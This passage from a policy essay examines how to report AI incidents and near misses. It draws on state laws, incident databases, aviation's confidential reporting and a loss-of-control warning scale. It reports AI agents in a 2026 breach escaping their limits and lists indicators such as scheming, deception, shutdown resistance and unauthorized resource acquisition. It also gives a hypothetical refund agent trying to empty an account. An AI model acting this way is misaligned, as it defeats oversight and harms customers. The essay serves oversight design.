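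The deception clause in the California and New York laws is the only trigger in the table that clearly applies before anyone is hurt. The EU defines a serious incident as one that has led, directly or indirectly, to harm or to a breach of the law. An aviation law modeled on this definition would have required a report on the Potomac collision, but not on the 85 closest radar encounters before it.

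A 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already tested California's definition. AI agents developed by OpenAI were involved, as Anand and colleagues mention. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A breach that injures nobody falls outside the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control, even if it clearly shows that agents have escaped their limits.

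The gap drew attention quickly. In August OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Jackson Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in response to alarm over such incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It would be useful to make any serious loss of control reportable, whether or not it causes an injury.

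Even that change would leave out most interactions between agents. The state laws require reports from the companies that develop frontier models, but a loop may involve agents acting for a shop, a supplier and several thousand customers. The shop, supplier and customers don't have to report anything under those laws, and the developer may not know the loop exists.

### Who finds incidents and where they record them

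Public databases define incidents more broadly than the laws do. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, includes both alleged harm and near harm. The AIAAIC repository also includes events that could have caused harm, whereas the OECD's incident monitor uses news reports to identify actual harm. These databases can help researchers find repeated problems, but they depend largely on what becomes public. A wrong payment that an employee quietly cancels will rarely appear in them.

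Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely look for them. The World Internet Conference found a similar gap among governments. Only six of the 24 countries it covered had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while 16 had them for identifying and monitoring risks.

Automated monitoring alone would leave these databases incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator who relied only on monitors might have missed those incidents or found them later. The share could be quite different for harmful actions by agents, because the study covered faults in cloud services. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

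If both groups search independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what they missed. Suppose monitors detect 60 incidents and people report 40, with 20 incidents on both lists. People found a third of the incidents known to the monitors, so they probably found about a third of all incidents. The estimated total is

60 × 40 / 20 = 120.

Together they found 80 different incidents, which leaves about 40 undetected. In practice, obvious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate is more informative than a count of reports, and a database could calculate it if each record included who noticed the incident first and who else noticed it independently.

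Shared-model failures are also hard to count. If one faulty model makes the same mistake at 300 companies, a database could record one incident or 300. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question. The practical answer is to keep one record for the fault and a separate entry for each company affected. Linking the entries would require every report to name the model and its version.

### Applying aviation's design to AI

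In aviation, pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names from the reports. An equivalent system for AI would need several kinds of reporter. The model developer's engineers know about failures in testing and internal use, while staff at the companies using the agents know about reversed payments and strange requests. Customers may be the only people who notice wrong advice. Software can also file reports automatically, without anyone having to risk their career.

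An engineer who reports an incident may fear dismissal, and a company may fear lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how systems in other industries encourage reporting by offering confidentiality and limited immunity. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

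Removing names from reports would protect developers less well than it protects pilots. The United States has thousands of pilots but only a few companies that build frontier models, and a description of how a model behaved may be enough to identify its maker. Many more companies use agents without building them, so anonymity could protect those companies better. For developers, it would be more realistic to keep reports confidential for a time and prevent regulators from using them as evidence. Regulators could still act on evidence they found elsewhere, as the FAA can. Full immunity would be a mistake because a company could escape responsibility for reckless behaviour by reporting it.

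*Beyond Training* (2026) also recommends separating the companies that operate a system, the regulator and the accident investigators, as aviation does. Without this separation, operators may suppress reports, or regulators may use them for political purposes. The outcome of the Post Office's investigations into its own accusations against sub-postmasters supports this advice. Independence alone would not be enough, since NASA is independent of the FAA but cannot make it act on a warning.

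The definition of a near miss is the hardest part to transfer to AI. In aviation, investigators can measure the distance between two aircraft and count the encounters within 500 feet. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many important AI failures look plausible and become a normal part of work before anyone recognises them as hazards. When a medical summary is slightly wrong, for example, there is no obvious moment at which disaster almost happened.

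A definition of a near miss for agents that take actions could use the number of remaining safeguards instead of distance. An event might count if the agent attempted something it had no permission to do, the result would have been serious and hard to reverse, and only one safeguard or luck prevented it. The event would qualify if the refund agent tried to empty a customer's account and a final payment check blocked it, but not if the agent tried to send an $80 refund twice. This definition follows the logic of the NRC's precursor programme, which estimates how much protection was left.

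Such a definition would still miss slow errors in advice, which outcomes analysis is better suited to detect. It would also miss many loops, because each agent may stay within its permissions throughout. Marketplaces would need a separate trigger for loops, such as an unusually large number of agents switching supplier within an hour.

### Warning levels from intelligence work

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests a different model in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Intelligence agencies watch for an attack by listing what an enemy would probably do beforehand, then recording which of those things have happened. They call the items on the list indicators and the documented cases indications. The institute applies this method to situations where people can no longer restrain an AI system or reverse what it has done.

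It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The documented cases then determine a warning level.

| Level | What people have documented |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
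| 3 | Several cases in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three or more indicators at once, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large |

Unlike most of the incident laws, this approach lets people raise the level before anyone is hurt. It also makes them decide beforehand which evidence would matter, so a warning is harder to explain away later. The institute reports that all seven indicators have each already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use, so the level should be at least 1 and probably higher.

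The levels are less useful for deciding what to do next. They depend on the number of cases, not their rate, so the level could rise simply because more people use AI or researchers look harder. A company with no reporting system could remain at level 0 while its agents caused serious problems. Measurable harm appears only at level 4, alongside signs that may come much earlier, such as concealment. The institute could fix some of these weaknesses by adding rates, such as cases per million agent runs, and by linking each level to a specific response.

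### Secrecy, cost and the number of reports

A near-miss report can reveal a company's methods, its customers' data or a weakness that attackers could use. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' activity raises privacy concerns, and that people can sometimes be identified even after a company has removed their names. These risks are good reasons to restrict who sees a detailed report and to delay publication until developers have fixed the weakness, but weaker reasons to withhold basic information. Details such as the model's version, the type of failure and the number of runs would be enough to reveal many shared problems.

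A more practical objection is the number of reports. The refund agent in the earlier example attempts about ten wrong payments a week. If 5,000 companies used similar agents and reported every attempt, they would send about 217,000 reports a month. NASA's aviation reporting system receives about 11,000 a month, and in the past its analysts fully processed only a fifth of what they received. Sidhu and colleagues note that high alert volumes already create a lot of work for the people who check them. A central office would have the same problem on a larger scale.

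Companies could instead send monthly counts of common events and agent runs, and write full reports only for the few events that came closest to serious harm. The 5,000 companies would then send 5,000 short tables a month, which software could check for sudden changes in any one model's error rate. Analysts would also need to read a random sample of the less serious cases, because nobody knows beforehand which small anomalies belong to the same failure.

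Reporting would still take work, which would be a burden especially for small firms that use agents but have no safety staff. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard reporting template and monitoring guidelines, which should make reports easier to write and compare. Model developers could reduce the work further by building the template into the tools their customers use, so that the tools automatically fill in the model, version and time when an action is blocked. An employee would then need to add only what the agent was trying to do and what stopped it.
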